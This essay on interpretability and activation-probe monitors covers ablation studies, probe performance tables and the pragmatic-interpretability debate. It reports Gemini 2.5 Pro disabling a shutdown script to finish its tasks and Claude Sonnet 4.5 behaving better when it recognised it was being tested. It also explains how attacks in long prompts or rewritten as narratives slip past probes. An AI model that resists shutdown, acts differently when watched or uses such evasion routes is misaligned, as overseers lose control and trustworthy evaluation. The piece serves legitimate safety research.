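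Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, give the full results for 270 models, all at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that separate the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all others. Models that had such a head when tested on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. Observation alone therefore helped predict how a model would behave on inputs unlike any it had seen.

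The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always attended more to the positions that break the nesting rule became worse at applying that rule to new strings. But many models had heads that attended to these positions only if the whole string ended with too many closing brackets, and these models became better at applying the rule. Their heads predicted that a model would use the nesting rule but made it worse at doing so, so strengthening those heads to promote the rule would probably have weakened it.

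Ablating the heads also had different effects on familiar and new strings. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testing the ablation only on familiar strings would have revealed little about what the heads do on new ones. This is direct evidence against assuming that causal findings carry over from familiar inputs to new ones.

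The study is less helpful to someone with a single large model. Li and colleagues could confirm that the attention pattern is associated with the nesting rule because they had hundreds of models and had tested them on the new strings. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for real-world models. Their association is also across models, whereas an error probe relies on an association across inputs to one model. But they found a similar result in 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, where ablating the predictive heads left behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged.

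### The argument for correlational detectors

1. A monitor needs only to be right often enough.
2. Explanations are costly and incomplete.

Therefore, prediction should be the test of research on a network's internals.

The second premise is hard to dispute for large models. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, but many behaviours that matter for safety unfold over thousands of tokens. The premise about monitors is also plausible, and companies now have experience with them.

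*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings to build probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The table compares two probes, both trained only on short prompts, with a language model that reads and judges the prompt.

| | Linear probe averaged over all tokens | Probe that takes the highest-scoring window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
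|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, because they reuse activations Gemini has already computed. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack. The window probe has a 91% chance of flagging it, but will also flag about 70 of the harmless prompts, so only about 1 flag in 78 is correct. That would be useless for blocking users, but a more expensive monitor could then check about 71 prompts instead of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues used a similar combination, in which Flash judged only the prompts where the probe's score was inconclusive. The combination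 made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

Anthropic has tested a similar system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to check everything with a language model. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it could not block anything.

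*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer probe from the company Reflection AI detected 93.1% of harmful passages in conversations with an AI agent, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The probe carries information forward from earlier tokens. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6%. The probe may have had an advantage because the researchers labelled the test passages in the same way as the more than one million passages used to train it.

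### Can anyone foresee when a monitor will fail?

The linear probe on Gemini missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose it gives a score of 5 to each of the 100 tokens in an attack and −1 to every other token, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (500 − 100)/200 = 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is about −1, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest average over any ten tokens gives 5 in both cases. But longer prompts also give harmless passages more chances to score highly by accident, and another probe that relied on maximum scores flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

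Predicting this failure required knowing about the probe, but not how Gemini works. Attacks rewritten as narratives also got past the window probe, 42.5% of the time. Predicting this would require knowing what the probe responds to in Gemini's activations and how rewriting an attack as a story changes that. Without that knowledge, developers can find such failures only by testing for them.

Developers can often fix a detector's failure once they have found it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise situations that could lead to serious harm. According to a post on the same study, *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, adding 32 labelled examples of the data a probe would face raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above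 0.97. This fix works only if somebody notices that the data have changed and labels some of the new cases.

The argument for detectors is therefore convincing when people can find and tolerate a monitor's misses. It doesn't establish that prediction should be the test for all research on a network's internals, because its first premise is only about monitors.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Nanda and others at Google DeepMind defend the broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025. They propose judging methods by their results on measurable tasks, and explain why their team gave up trying to reverse engineer networks completely. One reason is self-repair, which they say means "we can't get clean info from causal interventions". They now try the simplest methods first and write, "We do not need to achieve deep understanding to do impactful work".

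The main example is a problem Anthropic had when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that it was in a test. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, which take far more work to produce, did no better.

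This example is an intervention, so the pragmatic position is that researchers can use a causal effect without knowing its mechanism, not that correlation alone is enough. But according to the post, it is hard to tell whether such a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness or from a side effect of the steering. Researchers need at least some causal understanding to find out, and the answer determines whether 8% is a better estimate than zero.

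The post also warns that a method can do well on the chosen task and fail at the real goal. A lie detector might catch only models that openly write that they should lie, and miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues raise the same danger, citing the failure of probes on sparse features. They argue that the training data never determined which features should generalise, and that stating the necessary assumptions would have made the failure predictable. However, they offered this diagnosis after the failure, and predicting one in advance would support their approach more strongly.

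The two sides disagree less about detection than this dispute suggests. Joshi and colleagues argue that tasks differ in how precisely researchers must identify the variables inside a network. Classifying inputs into two groups requires knowing the activations only up to rotation, stretching and shifting, because a straight boundary between the groups stays straight under these changes. Steering requires finding the set of directions that carries a concept, and editing a fact requires separating the individual variables.

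One commenter on the Alignment Forum objected instead that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so judging research by its expected uses may discourage the most important discoveries. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* responds to this kind of worry by accepting that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but it argues that too many researchers already do.

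### The evidence needed for four tasks

| Task | Least evidence that would do | Test that would show it insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging answers for review | On recent answers, the detector catches enough errors without more false alarms than reviewers can handle | A random sample of unflagged answers contains more errors than expected |
| Diagnosing a recurring fault | Changing the suspected cause changes the fault as predicted, and comparable changes do not | The diagnosis makes a wrong prediction about a new case |
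| Repairing the fault | On new inputs, the repair corrects many more answers than it spoils | The fault returns when someone rephrases the question, or an arbitrary change works equally well |
| Assuring that it will not recur | Tests of every permitted input, or an account of every way the network could produce the fault | Someone finds one input that brings the fault back |

A probe that flags answers for review can read a copy of a signal even if the model doesn't use that copy, since reviewers need only a good shortlist. But reviewers won't see the errors it misses unless they also check a sample of the unflagged answers. If the detector is expected to leave errors in 1% of these, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 10. If reviewers find 30, the detector has got worse, and the developer needs new labelled examples or a different detector.

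A diagnosis needs an intervention, but that intervention can sometimes be a change to the prompt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished its assigned maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. A polite request to allow the shutdown was not enough, but the model always complied when researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. This supports the diagnosis of confusion, although a more forceful instruction might also have worked on a model that was not confused. Testing an equally forceful instruction that left the conflict unresolved would help distinguish these explanations.

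If a model answers 36 + 59 with 85, changing the prompt may not show which internal step failed, so the developer would have to overwrite the activation thought to hold the carry. Several explanations could still fit the result, so the developer should test new sums for which those explanations predict different answers.

The developer may be able to repair the fault without diagnosing it. They could send every sum to a calculator, or fine-tune the model on sums with carries and check the results. Causal evidence matters more if the repair changes selected activations, because steering along a direction used to detect errors has often failed to correct them.

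Assurance is the most demanding task, but it doesn't always require a causal account either. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. If the wording of the prompt is fixed and the model doesn't choose its tokens at random, the developer can test them all. For open-ended questions this is impossible, and a sample supports only a limited promise. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n random tests is

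(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If a developer runs 3,000 such tests and sees no failures, they can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which still allows up to a million failures in a billion answers. This limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

Some single-layer bracket models classified new strings by their first symbol alone, so any string that began with an opening bracket counted as balanced. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong and the models were almost always right, so no test on familiar strings would have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from an early stage of training.

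Barez and colleagues therefore consider mechanistic analysis most necessary for showing that a model lacks a capability, or for guarantees that go beyond the tested inputs. Such an analysis would have to cover backup components and leftover shortcuts, and nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Developers instead pay people to search for failures. Cunningham and colleagues did this with an earlier version of their system, which had no probes. The paid testers sent 569,000 queries without finding a single method that extracted detailed answers to all the forbidden questions, but experts outside that programme later found such methods.
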